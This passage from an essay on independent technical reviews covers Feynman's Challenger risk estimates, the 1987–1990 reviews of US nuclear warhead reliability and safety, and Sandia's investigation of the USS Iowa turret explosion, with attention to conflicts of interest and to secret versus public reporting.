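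The slips revealed what two hours of briefing had not because people answered separately and Feynman asked for a number. In a joint briefing the senior person tends to answer for everyone, and a subordinate who disagrees has to contradict the boss in front of a stranger. People who speak later have also heard the earlier answers, so three people who agree may be repeating one opinion. The Marshall engineers' agreement was more informative because they wrote their answers before seeing anyone else's. Asking for a number helped because everyone in the room could have called the engines reliable and meant a failure rate anywhere from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100,000. Reinartz had done the opposite on the night before the launch, when he asked people at three sites to object aloud to a decision that Thiokol's managers had just announced.

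The method exposes a disagreement but does not show who is right. Engineers who work on the same engine may share a mistake, and four people in one room have little anonymity. The engine estimates in Appendix F also show that the division was not simply between engineers and managers.

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a flight to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
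| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Feynman, for unknown faults alone | at least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The estimate from Rocketdyne's engineers was closer to that of NASA's managers than to that of Marshall's engineers, and the independent engineer's was the most pessimistic. With so few estimates this may be chance, but it is what one would expect if people with more at stake in the engine were more confident in it. Feynman worked out his own estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half of that period. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess was equivalent to at least one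 surprise in 500 engine-missions. He did not triple the rate for the shuttle's three engines, because some failures would affect only one engine and the crew could abort with the other two.

### Where 1 in 100,000 came from

NASA had promoted the shuttle as a kind of airliner from the beginning. In 1981, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, it assured the public that the shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747. NASA produced numerical estimates only because the government required them before approving the launch of *Galileo*, a spacecraft that carried plutonium to generate electricity.

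IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traced these estimates. The J. H. Wiggins Company, which did the first study, noted that other solid-fuel rockets had failed between 1 time in 59 and 1 in 34. The committee overseeing the contract decided to assume 1 in 1,000 for each booster, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative, arguing that the old data included outdated motors and that NASA had improved the new ones. In 1983 a second contractor, Teledyne, criticised this choice as arbitrary and made "apparently per sponsor direction", and put the rate at around 1 in 100. In its own 1985 analysis, NASA classed a fracture of the booster's case or joints as "remote", which a separate table defined as 1 in 100,000.

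Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a House committee that the actual risk would be 1 in 100,000, "and that is our design objective". He said NASA had reached the figure by engineering judgement because it did not think it had the statistics. The engineers' figure was close to the record of real rockets, while the managers had reported a target as an estimate.

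NASA's managers had a reason to distrust statistics. During the Apollo programme, General Electric calculated that the chance of landing a man on the moon and bringing him home was below 5 percent. NASA's administrator feared how the public would react to the number and disbanded the work. Apollo then landed six crews and brought them all home. Because of the bad estimate, NASA stopped collecting the data it would have needed to make a better one.

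### What 24 successes could prove

A reader can compare the two rates by calculating how probable NASA's actual flight record would be under each. If the chance of losing a shuttle is *p* on every flight, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of exactly one loss in *n* flights is *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. For each record, dividing its probability under one rate by its probability under the other shows how strongly the evidence favours the first rate over the second.

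| Record | Probability at 1 in 100 | Probability at 1 in 100,000 | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 flights, no losses | 78.6% | 99.98% | managers, by 1.3 to 1 |
| 25 flights, one loss | 19.6% | 0.025% | engineers, by 786 to 1 |
| 135 flights, two losses | 23.8% | 0.00009% | engineers, by about 263,000 to 1 |

The 24 successes were only weak evidence for the managers' figure, because even if the engineers were right, NASA had nearly a four in five chance of getting that far without a loss. But a loss on any one flight was a thousand times more likely on the engineers' figure than on the managers'. Someone who initially thought the managers 1,000 times as likely to be right as the engineers should have raised those odds to about 1,270 to 1 after the 24 successes, then lowered them to 1.3 to 1 after *Challenger*.

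A short run without accidents cannot show that a system is extremely safe. It would have taken 299 successful flights in a row for the evidence to favour the managers' figure over the engineers' by even 20 to 1. That would still not have established the managers' figure, since a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would also usually produce such a run. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, which would take 820 years at one flight a day.

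The loss also did not prove that the failure rate was exactly 1 in 100. One loss in 25 flights would be about twice as likely at a rate of 1 in 25 as at 1 in 100. Comparing a claimed rate with the flight record can rule out claims that are wrong by orders of magnitude, but it is a poor way to choose between figures this close.

Counting safe returns also ignores much of the evidence. Feynman argued that a vehicle with a failure rate near 1 in 100 would show problems and near failures long before its first loss, and the shuttle had shown many. NASA treated them as proof of a safety margin. After hot gas burned a third of the way through the radius of an O-ring, officials noted that a ring in a test had failed only when cut a full radius deep, and claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under its ordinary load.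 The designers never meant the beam to crack, so the remaining two thirds are not a safety factor.

He found similar reasoning about cracks in the engines' turbine blades. The original rule was to certify a part for half the time that two samples had run without failing, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aircraft, counted a crack as a failure. NASA later allowed blades to run for 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which inspectors had already found a crack. It then argued that only a complete fracture, which no engine had yet had, should count as a failure.

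### The risk in retrospect

The shuttles stopped flying in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, or about one loss in 68 flights. According to IEEE Spectrum, a NASA contractor had estimated a similar rate in December 1988, 1 in 78, with an uncertainty of a factor of two.

In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used NASA's final risk model and 30 years of flight data to estimate the risk of the early flights. Orr (2015) quotes the result for the first flight as 1 in 12. Hamlin found that the risk did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell sharply only after the accidents revealed those causes, and by the end it was almost ten times lower, or very roughly 1 in 100. So the engineers of 1986 were probably too optimistic too, though by far less than the managers. At a risk of 1 in 12 on every flight,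 NASA would have had only a 12% chance of 24 successes in a row. These figures come from a model rather than a count of failures, and the people who built it knew which parts had failed.

Even without a shuttle accident, Ullian's count of old rockets was enough to show that 1 in 100,000 was absurd. John Shannon, a later shuttle programme manager, said in an interview reposted by collectSPACE that there had been "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was, but that is true only of the exact figure.

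Feynman judged only the shuttle's flight software favourably. He praised a separate group of testers who acted like hostile customers and tried to find faults in every new version. Orr catalogues errors in that software that put crews' lives at risk, and quotes a retrospective estimate of a 1 in 600 chance that a software error would kill the first crew during ascent. The checking process deserved Feynman's praise, but the software was less safe than readers of Appendix F might have assumed.

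### A public review after the deaths

The Rogers Commission had advantages that few confidential reviewers have. It published its hearings and reproduced Thiokol's charts and final telefax, so readers could check much of its reasoning. But it first learned some of its most important information in private. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California told Feynman about scorched O-rings before the commission's first meeting. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, came unasked to a closed session and disclosed that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch. Feynman found that the public sessions mostly repeated what the commission had already heard in closed ones.

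The commission also knew that the shuttle had failed, and roughly where, before it questioned anyone. Reviewers who work before an accident, such as the adviser who approved a defective safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft, have no wreckage to help them judge whose claims to doubt. If Feynman had handed out his slips in 1985, he would probably have found the same gap between the estimates, but he would have had to argue from earlier rocket failures and eroded O-rings against an unbroken record of successful shuttle flights.

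Even on this commission, Feynman's findings were nearly left out of the report. In Feynman's account, the executive officer, Alton Keel, said he had shown them to everybody, but the commissioners Feynman asked had not seen them. Keel then crossed out whole sections as repetition of the main report. Meanwhile, Rogers added a tenth recommendation, that the government and the nation continue to support NASA, which the commission had never discussed at a meeting. Feynman sent a telegram demanding that Rogers remove his signature unless the recommendation was dropped and his findings appeared uncut as an appendix. They compromised by including the appendix and turning the recommendation into a concluding thought that "urges" support instead of strongly recommending it. This is only Feynman's side of the quarrel, and he said afterwards that Rogers had run the commission well. Feynman was in a strong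 position to object, because he had a Nobel Prize and no employer with an interest in the shuttle, and the commission badly wanted his signature.

The commission also asked for an outside audit of NASA's risk assessments, and the National Research Council spent 14 months on one. According to IEEE Spectrum, the council's committee concluded in January 1988 that NASA's analyses left out the relative probabilities of different hazards and so did not measure risk.

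## Cleared outsiders and the safety of nuclear warheads, 1987 to 1990

Unlike the Rogers Commission, reviewers of American nuclear warheads could not publish their evidence, because the government kept most of the warheads' history of faults secret. In 1987 six members of Congress asked Ray Kidder, a physicist with access to the secret record, whether the United States had to continue underground nuclear tests to be sure that its stockpile worked. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three other physicists whether the weapons were safe from accidents. Each review produced a secret report for Congress and a public one.

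### Two reports from one laboratory

A comprehensive test ban would have ended all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty still allowed. According to von Hippel's *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, opponents of a ban argued until 1978 mainly that the Soviet Union could hide small tests. When the Carter administration resumed negotiations that year, the opponents turned to reliability, arguing that warheads age and that, without tests, failures in old ones might go unnoticed.

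Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, was a party to this dispute. In *A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible*, published in *Science*, Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel (1987) proposed limiting tests to 1 kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, apart from about one larger test a year to check reliability. George Miller and Paul Brown of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed many of the warheads, were among those who replied that the existing limit of 150 kilotons should stay. Readers of *Science* could follow the argument but could not look up what had gone wrong with each warhead.

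In March 1987 the six members of Congress, including Senator Edward Kennedy and Les Aspin, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, wrote to Livermore's director, Roger Batzel. They expected to consider legislation on testing that year and wanted an independent technical review from Kidder, who worked at Livermore. They listed documents for him to read, three of which were secret: a contractor's report on reliability under a test ban, an addendum that Batzel had given to a House hearing, and the Energy Department's answers to a congressman's questions. Kidder had already written short analyses of some of this material, so the lawmakers probably knew roughly what he thought.

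Batzel agreed to the request, but replied that Kidder lacked extensive experience of the subject and had no recent responsibility for designing warheads or judging their reliability. He therefore asked Miller, who ran all the laboratory's weapons work, to send Congress a separate analysis. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) reprinted both letters.

Each side had chosen an author whose answer it could probably predict, so either report alone would have been weak evidence. Two opposed reports on much the same record were more useful, because readers could see which facts neither author disputed.

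### Fourteen faulty designs

Both reports came out in October 1987. In the foreword to *Maintaining the U.S. Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons*, Kidder (1987) described the public version as an abridgement of his classified study. He and the laboratory's authors agreed that the warheads then in service were reliable, but disagreed about how to keep them that way.

| Question | Kidder | Miller and colleagues |
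|---|---|---|
| Were the warheads of 1987 reliable? | Yes, with a high degree of confidence | Yes, their reliability was very high |
| What did past faults show about them? | Little, if anything | That nuclear tests would remain necessary |
| Could the laboratories rebuild them without nuclear tests? | Yes | Perhaps for a few years, while people with test experience remained |
| What should the government do? | Fund a programme to prepare for the end of testing | Study the effects of tighter limits, and test more before accepting any |

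Defenders of nuclear testing often cited problems with 14 warhead designs since 1958, and Kidder reviewed those problems. Miller and colleagues reported that a third of all designs deployed since 1958, probably the same 14, had needed nuclear tests after they entered service. Nuclear testing had first revealed the problem in three quarters of these cases. The designers had considered all these warheads reliable and adequately tested when they entered the stockpile.

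These figures support the laboratory's conclusion only if the warheads of 1987 resembled the earlier ones. If they did, about a third of them could be expected to need a nuclear test eventually. But engineers had already found and corrected the old faults, and a design that has served for ten years without trouble differs from a typical new one. Inspectors using other methods might also have later found some of the faults that nuclear tests revealed.

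Some critics blamed the old problems on a lack of thorough testing before the warheads entered service. Miller and colleagues answered that no warhead was ever thoroughly tested. The laboratories usually exploded fewer than ten examples of a design in 20 years, so they could not test it under every condition it might encounter.

They also doubted that anybody could rebuild a warhead exactly. Suppliers close, regulations forbid old materials, and workers fill gaps in the written instructions with techniques that nobody records. Two recent warheads, one of them a rebuilt design, had produced smaller explosions than experienced designers predicted, and the designers still could not explain why. For comparison, the authors described the US Navy's effort to rebuild the motors of an old missile for Britain. A substitute insulating material met the original specification but wore away faster than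 the old one, which the engineers discovered only when they fired a complete motor.

The laboratory's best argument was about the skill of its weapons experts and did not depend on the 14 designs. Most faults in the stockpile had not required a nuclear test to correct, but the people who corrected them had learned their judgement from earlier tests. Miller and colleagues thought this skill might begin to fade within three to five years if testing stopped, as they said it had during the pause from 1958 to 1961. Even if Kidder was right about the warheads of 1987, the laboratory could have been right that experts would be less skilled by 2000 without further tests.

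Miller and colleagues also cited a supporting review by a committee that advised the University of California, which ran Livermore. The committee had spent many days at the weapons laboratories, received secret briefings and endorsed the laboratories' main technical points. Miller and colleagues called its study far deeper than any other independent review. The study was better informed than an outsider's, but the committee worked for the university that managed Livermore.

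The dispute also made more of the record public. Miller and colleagues wrote that they were publishing many facts in an unclassified document for the first time, and they had more reason to do so because Kidder was also preparing a public report.

### Thirty years without a test

The United States stopped testing in 1992. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (November 2025), Miller defended this policy against Mark Schneider, an analyst who wanted tests to resume. Miller wrote that much of the 1987 list concerned problems from early in the development of the modern stockpile, and that these problems were extremely unlikely to matter today. Kidder had said much the same at the time about the 14 designs. Miller also wrote that tests had never certified a warhead, because certification had always rested on expert judgement. In 1987, however, he and his colleagues had called tests "the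 final arbiters" of the designers' judgements.

He had reasons to change his emphasis. The government had paid for three decades of experiments without nuclear explosions, and supercomputers had become about ten million times more capable. In 1987 nobody could have been sure that this would be enough.

The government also did not follow Kidder's plan to rebuild proven warheads when necessary. A 1997 article in *Nature*, listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Reports by Ray Kidder*, found serious flaws in the official programme and recommended rebuilding instead. A 2002 National Research Council study, summarised in the National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), took a position between the two. The study was positive about doing without tests, provided that the laboratories kept good staff, inspected the stockpile more intensively and were disciplined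 about changing the original designs.

Nobody has exploded the warheads since 1992, so the case that they work depends on assessments by the laboratories' directors and the military commander responsible for them. The years since then are not comparable to the shuttle's flight record, in which each safe return was at least a small piece of evidence. Schneider, as Miller quotes him, alleges that the laboratories have acquired "vested interests" in the programme that replaced testing. In 1987 a critic could have accused the same laboratories of a vested interest in testing. The laboratories' incentives are a reason to check their conclusions, but cannot show whether those conclusions are wrong.

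### Conflicting testimony in May 1990

According to von Hippel, the laboratories' main argument against a test ban had shifted from reliability to safety by 1990. If a fire or crash sets off the ordinary high explosive in a warhead, it can scatter the warhead's plutonium as dust that people breathe in, even without a nuclear explosion. Crashes of two American bombers, in 1966 and 1968, had contaminated wide areas this way. An accidental nuclear explosion would be far worse, but none had ever happened.

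On 23 May 1990 Energy Department officials told the Senate Armed Services Committee that several types of warhead had had safety problems but that all were now safe. The directors of the three weapons laboratories disagreed at the same hearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). They said the warhead on the SRAM-A, a short-range missile, was not safe and wanted it removed from bombers waiting on runways for an order to take off. Meanwhile the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney, said the W88 warhead on the Navy's new Trident II missile was safe "when properly and safely deployed" and met all current nuclear explosive safety standards.

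The witnesses used "safe" in different senses. Defense Department policy required "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", so an official could call a weapon safe if it was as safe as its military job allowed. The laboratory directors were thinking of a particular warhead in a burning aircraft, but they too were vague about the odds. John Nuckolls of Livermore told reporters that the chance of an accident with the missiles was much less than 1 in 100, which could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

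The directors also had an interest in the outcome, because alarm about safety helped their case for new designs, which needed nuclear tests. But this motive does not explain their advice about the SRAM-A, since the Air Force could take missiles off bombers without testing. In June, before any outside reviewer had reported, Cheney announced that the missile would come off alert. The first warnings about it had come 16 years earlier.

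### What the panel published and what it kept secret

That June the House Armed Services Committee also recruited a panel. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who had long advised the government, chaired it. The other members were John Foster, a former director of Livermore, and Charles Townes of Berkeley, who had advised the Reagan administration on strategic weapons. The committee let the panel decide what it needed to examine, and the Secretary of Energy promised his department's full cooperation.

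The panel reported in December. According to the public version of its report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the panel asked how the government could check safety better, whether its safety criteria were appropriate, and whether the actual weapons met them. It answered the first two questions publicly and put its analysis of individual weapons in a secret section.

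Even in the public version, the panel wrote that most of the stockpile would need modification to meet modern safety criteria, unless the government retired the weapons first. About half the weapons had modern protection against accidental arming, and only a quarter contained a type of explosive that is much less likely to go off in a crash. For some weapons, nobody had the data needed for a credible safety analysis.

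The government's criteria, set in 1968, included a limit of one in a million on the chance that an accident would cause a premature nuclear detonation. The panel thought such targets worth having but wrote that nobody could confirm that warheads met them in every possible accident. Past calculations had already turned out to be inadequate and sometimes misleading. Until a few years earlier, computers could model an accidental explosion only in two dimensions. Three-dimensional models then showed that, for some warheads, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than experts had believed.

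Drell's panel also wrote that in any dispute, a weapon's supporters should have to show that it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the opposite rule on the night before the *Challenger* launch, when they had to show that launching was unsafe. The panel wanted the two responsible secretaries to hear about missing data before they approved a weapon.

The panel also examined why known problems had lasted so long. A presidential task group had complained in 1985 that the government had identified ways to make the stockpile safer in 1973 but did not start modifying weapons until 1984. Another review had warned in 1988 that attention to safety had waned. The government responded by creating new committees, but Drell's panel found that these had conflicts of interest. On some of them, officers judged weapons that their own service wanted, and some members of one committee outranked its chairman,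 a one-star admiral. The panel proposed independent "Red Teams" that would search for faults in each weapon and could go directly to top officials if the designers would not listen.

### SRAM-A and Trident II

Cheney had taken the SRAM-A off alert, but the Air Force kept it in reserve. The panel thought this was not enough, because crews would load the missiles again in a crisis, when people would be under great stress. It was more complimentary about nuclear artillery shells, where the government had moved quickly to repair the most serious fault.

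The Trident II was a harder case because it was new. In 1983 officials chose the more sensitive explosive for its warhead to preserve the missile's range, and judged the loss of safety too small to matter. The warheads also sat close to a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate. The Navy loaded each missile into its submarine with the warheads already attached, so the panel worried about an accident during loading.

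It described publicly how a safer choice in 1983 would have affected the missile's performance. With the less sensitive explosive, the missile could have kept its range and carried seven warheads instead of eight. It could also have carried all eight with about 10% less range, or with modestly smaller explosions. Safer fuel in the motor nearest the warheads would have reduced the range by less than 4%. The Navy could also remove the danger in loading by attaching the warheads after the missile was in the submarine.

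The panel recommended an immediate policy review and more data to determine "how well, or whether" the missile and its warhead met modern safety standards. It did not tell the government to redesign the missile. Cheney had said in May that the warhead met every current standard. He may have had a narrower set of standards in mind, but the panel plainly did not think the evidence was complete. The government did not act on the Trident II as it had on the SRAM-A. Production of the warhead had stopped by December, but this was because the plant that made its plutonium parts had shut down.

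In June 1991, according to Hansard (1991), the Earl of Arran cited the review when answering questions in the House of Lords about Britain's own Trident programme. He said that the panel had not found American weapons unsafe, and that all three members had testified that the stockpile was safe. This is compatible with the report, since a weapon can fall short of modern criteria and still be very unlikely to have an accident. But someone who heard only his answer would not have learned that most of the stockpile needed modification. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, published by the Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy group, later described the arsenal as safe against accidental nuclear explosion and said that retiring older weapons had resolved many of the panel's concerns.

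### Secret and public versions

People without a clearance could not read the secret section in 1990, but they had some protection. Congress had chosen the reviewers, so the departments under review could not replace them with friendlier ones. Members of Congress could also compare the two versions and would have noticed if the public one gave a false impression of the secret one. A company's redaction of a report about itself lacks this check unless someone independent of the company reads the full text. This issue arises for METR's 2026 assessment inside Anthropic.

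The protection was incomplete because the government that owned the weapons also controlled the classification rules, and few members of Congress could check a physicist's calculations. Members could still judge whether the panel had addressed the right questions and whether its public findings followed from its secret ones.

### A small community of experts

Everyone who carried out these reviews came from the community that had designed the weapons or advised the government about them. Kidder worked at Livermore, and Foster had run the laboratory. Foster later chaired another panel on the stockpile. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, was a co-author of its report to Congress (Agnew, Foster and colleagues, 2003, *FY 2003 Report to Congress*). People who have worked together for decades may hesitate to call each other's work dangerous, and they may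 also share mistakes. Any expert who relied on the two-dimensional calculations would have been liable to underestimate the risk, and consulting two more such experts would not have revealed the error.

The reply is that hardly anyone else could have done the work. The panel described nuclear weapons science as a narrow specialty concentrated in a few contractors and government laboratories. Batzel had found even Kidder underqualified, although Kidder was a respected physicist at Batzel's own laboratory. If reviewers must have recent design experience, only the people responsible for a warhead are qualified to review it.

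The experts also disagreed more than the objection implies. Kidder contradicted the head of his own laboratory's weapons programme, and the laboratory directors contradicted the department that funded them. So it seems too strong to dismiss a finding because an insider made it. It is better to ask whether the finding suits the community's interests. The panel's call to fund the laboratories to develop radically safer warheads greatly served their interests, so it deserved more scrutiny than the panel's criticism of official safety checks, which did little for them.

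Kidder disputed this recommendation. In July 1990 Dante Fascell, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had asked him how many nuclear tests would be needed to improve the weapons' safety. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, Kidder called their nuclear safety record perfect. He and the panel largely agreed, according to von Hippel, about the faults in existing weapons and the near-term repairs. But Kidder thought that radically new designs would require a very large number of tests, damage arms control and perhaps not be worth the cost. He preferred simpler measures, such as ending peacetime flights with nuclear weapons aboard.

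Von Hippel attributed the difference mainly to politics. Kidder valued a test ban, while the panel did not discuss one and apparently feared that a plutonium accident would turn the public against nuclear weapons altogether. Neither a clearance nor a physics degree qualifies anyone to settle that disagreement, or to decide whether a safer Trident II was worth giving up one warhead per missile. Because the panel had published that tradeoff, people outside the community could argue about it.

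## The USS Iowa explosion and the outside laboratory, 1989 to 1991

An explosion aboard the battleship USS *Iowa* killed 47 sailors on 19 April 1989. The Navy concluded that one of the dead had probably caused it on purpose, and that the guns and gunpowder were safe. Scientists from Sandia National Laboratories, another of the nuclear weapons laboratories, then reviewed the explosion. They could do experiments, while the physicists who reviewed American warheads had to rely on old test records and calculations. Sandia's work showed that the gunpowder could explode by accident, and in 1991 the Navy withdrew its accusation. Nobody has established what caused the explosion.

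### Loading a 16-inch gun

*Iowa* had nine guns that fired projectiles 16 inches wide, three to a turret. Sailors loaded each gun through its open rear end, the breech, using a powered rammer. It pushed in the projectile at about 14 feet per second, then the silk bags of propellant at only 1 or 2 feet per second. One man controlled the rammer's speed and distance with a hand lever, according to *Battleships* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. No safety device prevented him from ramming the propellant at the speed meant for the projectile.

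Each bag held about 94 pounds of propellant pellets, stacked upright in eight layers. To bring every bag to the same weight, workers laid a variable number of pellets on their sides at the front. This "trim layer" pressed against the next bag's pad of black powder, which ignited the propellant when the gun fired.

On 19 April five bags of propellant ignited in the centre gun of the second turret while its breech was still open, killing everyone who was loading it. Just before the explosion, someone had reported an unidentified problem with that gun.

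### The Navy's case against Clayton Hartwig

A single officer, Richard Milligan, led the Navy's investigation, with help from a technical team and the Naval Investigative Service. The technical team considered seven kinds of accidental cause, including friction, static electricity and impact, and later also considered sabotage. In September 1989 the Navy announced that Clayton Hartwig, a gun captain who died in the explosion, had most probably placed a detonator between two of the powder bags.

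The Navy described Hartwig as depressed over a failed friendship and relied on a psychological analysis by the FBI, which judged him capable of deliberately causing the explosion. His family denied that he was suicidal. After hours of interrogation, a shipmate told investigators that Hartwig had threatened to blow up the turret, but he withdrew the statement three days later. Nobody told the FBI's analysts about the withdrawal before they wrote their analysis. The Los Angeles Times' *Iowa's Skipper Agrees Sabotage Caused Blast* reports that the ship's captain, Fred Moosally, accepted at a Senate hearing in December that the explosion was sabotage but would not say that Hartwig did it. In March 1990 the House Armed Services Committee called the FBI's analysis the investigation's single major fault.

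The physical evidence was residue on the projectile's rotating band, a copper ring around its base. At first the technical team thought the residue came from an explosive device with a timer. An FBI laboratory found no sign of one, and by the end of October the team had abandoned the timer. It then proposed a chemical device made of calcium hypochlorite, brake fluid and steel wool. The Navy had already publicly blamed Hartwig before its experts settled on what he was supposed to have used. It continued to blame him because it still believed it had ruled out every accidental cause.

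If the Navy's explanation was wrong, other crews were in danger. Four battleships carried these guns, and the Navy had spent about $435 million returning each ship to service. Milligan found that most of the men in the turret were not properly qualified and that they had loaded an unauthorised combination of powder and projectile, but he concluded that neither failing had caused the explosion. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Defense Secretary Dick Cheney agreed that the guns were safe. By November *Iowa* was firing its guns again in the Mediterranean, with GAO staff on board observing.

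The officer who led the technical team also had a potential conflict of interest. He had commanded the Navy centre that bagged much of *Iowa*'s powder, so a finding that the powder was at fault might have reflected badly on him.

### Congress finds a laboratory

Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and two other members of Congress asked GAO to check the Navy's work. GAO found the tests too technical to judge for itself. The National Science Foundation and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment both suggested Sandia, which agreed to help in November 1989. Sandia also worked for the government, but it worked for the Energy Department, and the Navy had not chosen it.

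Sandia tested powder from *Iowa*, inspected the turrets and worked alongside Navy chemists. It later thanked the Navy for its extensive cooperation. But Sandia arrived late, after the Navy and the FBI had examined every part of the rotating band, and the samples were by then too old to test for brake fluid. Sandia never got to examine the Navy's best evidence for a chemical device, which was one fibre encrusted with calcium. Its scientists also did not know at first what had happened to the projectiles from the turret's other two guns.

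### Steel wool on three projectiles

The Navy had set off charges in test guns and reported that only a chemical device left residue like *Iowa*'s. It said "simple contamination" could not produce the same result. Sandia looked for the same materials in places the explosion could not have reached.

The two other projectiles, which Sandia located in late 1990, were ideal for this comparison because they had been in the same turret on the same day, but behind closed breeches. The centre projectile also had grooves towards the front of its rotating band that a copper fin had sealed off from the explosion. Sandia's final report, published in GAO's *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991), describes the findings.

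| Material | The Navy's explanation | Sandia's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Iron fibres | Steel wool from the device | Steel wool was on all three projectiles and in the sealed grooves |
| Calcium and chlorine | Calcium hypochlorite from the device | Levels were similar elsewhere in the turret, and test devices left much more chlorine |
| Glycols, a group of chemicals | Brake fluid from the device | They were in a cleaning fluid that sailors used on the guns, and in large amounts to free the stuck projectile |
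| A plastic fragment | The bag that held the device | The Navy had no record that it came from the part of the band exposed to the explosion |

The fibres were also hard to reconcile with a device. Their manganese content varied too much for them to have come from one pad of steel wool. Sandia calculated that the burning propellant would have heated fibres this thin close to or past their melting point within a twentieth of a second, but they still had sharp edges. The Navy's test explosions with chemical devices had left almost no steel wool in the same part of the band. Sandia acknowledged weaknesses in some of these tests, such as a badly worn gun barrel.

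Residue that would probably be there with or without a device is, by Bayes' rule, weak evidence of one. The low chlorine was, if anything, slight evidence against a device. In May 1990, before examining the other two projectiles, Sandia had said that it could neither prove nor disprove the Navy's theory. In August 1991 it concluded that there was "no explicit physical evidence" of a device. GAO's short public summary of the final report kept the older wording, so anyone who read only the summary would not have learned how much weaker the Navy's case had become.

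### The drop tests

Sandia and the Navy agreed that the powder was chemically stable and that the rammer had pushed it too far into the gun, which they called an overram. The Navy estimated the overram at 21 inches. Sandia first estimated it at 24 inches, enough to squeeze the powder bags against the projectile.

The Navy and Sandia disagreed about the speed of the ram. The Navy had found the rammer's lever at a slow setting, but Sandia calculated that the explosion could have moved it. The operator of the small lift that brought powder up to the gun normally lowered it right after unloading. A slow ram would have given him 20 to 30 seconds to begin lowering it, but the lift was still up. The man at the rammer was also working his first live firing. None of this proved that the ram was fast.

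The Navy had concluded that impact played no part in the explosion, but its early ramming tests used bags filled with wooden pellets. Sandia dropped weights on real propellant more than 400 times, in devices up to 8 inches wide. It found that pellets in the trim layer could crack and throw off burning fragments that could light the black powder in the next bag. Bags with only a few trim pellets ignited most easily.

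Navy scientists at Indian Head, Maryland, later repeated one of these experiments and needed 1.7 times as much energy to ignite the powder. Humidity seems to explain the difference. It was 20 to 30 percent during Sandia's tests and above 90 percent at Indian Head, and Sandia's separate tests on single pellets showed that humidity had an effect of about the same size.

Small devices could not settle what would happen in a real gun, where the bags bulge and tear and so absorb some of the blow. Sandia asked for tests with full-size bags, which the Navy agreed to do after Nunn wrote to its senior admiral in May 1990. At Dahlgren, Virginia, Navy staff strapped five bags into a stack and put a weight of about 800 pounds on top to represent the rammer. They then dropped the whole assembly onto a steel plate. An object that falls *h* feet lands at

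√(2 × 32.2 × *h*) feet per second

so a drop of 3 feet ends at about 14 feet per second, the rammer's top speed.

On 24 May, on the eighteenth drop, the bags exploded and destroyed the apparatus. The Navy immediately stopped all firing of 16-inch guns and reopened its investigation. Sandia and GAO testified to Nunn's committee the next day. Nunn said their findings would "essentially eviscerate the Navy's conclusion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *GAO’s Report to Senate Fails to Back Iowa Blast Theory*.

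A shorter series of tests could easily have missed the danger. Sandia later estimated that a top-speed overram had about a 1 in 11 chance of igniting a load with few trim pellets. At those odds, a series of ten drops would produce no explosion about 40% of the time.

The Navy had blamed Hartwig partly by elimination, so its case depended on the general claim that no accident could have ignited the powder. More interviews with his friends and relatives could not have tested this claim, because his state of mind has no bearing on whether gunpowder explodes when something hits it. Anyone with enough powder and a heavy weight could test it, and one explosion was enough to refute it. The scientists whom the Admiralty consulted in 1871 had no comparable way to test a battleship's stability. Because the explosion happened in the Navy's own test, the Navy also could not blame Sandia's equipment.

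### One chance in 16

The drop test showed that an accident was possible, but not how likely it was. To estimate this, Sandia needed to know how many bags had a dangerously small trim layer. The Navy inspected more than 3,000 bags from the same lot as *Iowa*'s and found that 4.43% had between 1 and 12 trim pellets, the most sensitive range. Such a bag was dangerous in any of the four positions behind the front one, so the chance of a sensitive load was

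1 − (1 − 0.0443)⁴ = 16.6%

The Navy also did full-scale ramming tests at Dahlgren, using the rammer from *Iowa*'s damaged gun. From these and roughly 600 other tests, Sandia put the chance that a top-speed overram would ignite a sensitive load at 8.7%. Multiplying that by the chance that a random load is sensitive gives 1.4%, or about 1 in 70. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the chance for a random load could have been as high as 1 in 16. Sandia had not tested every way that pellets might shift in a bag, so it did not rule out more dangerous arrangements.

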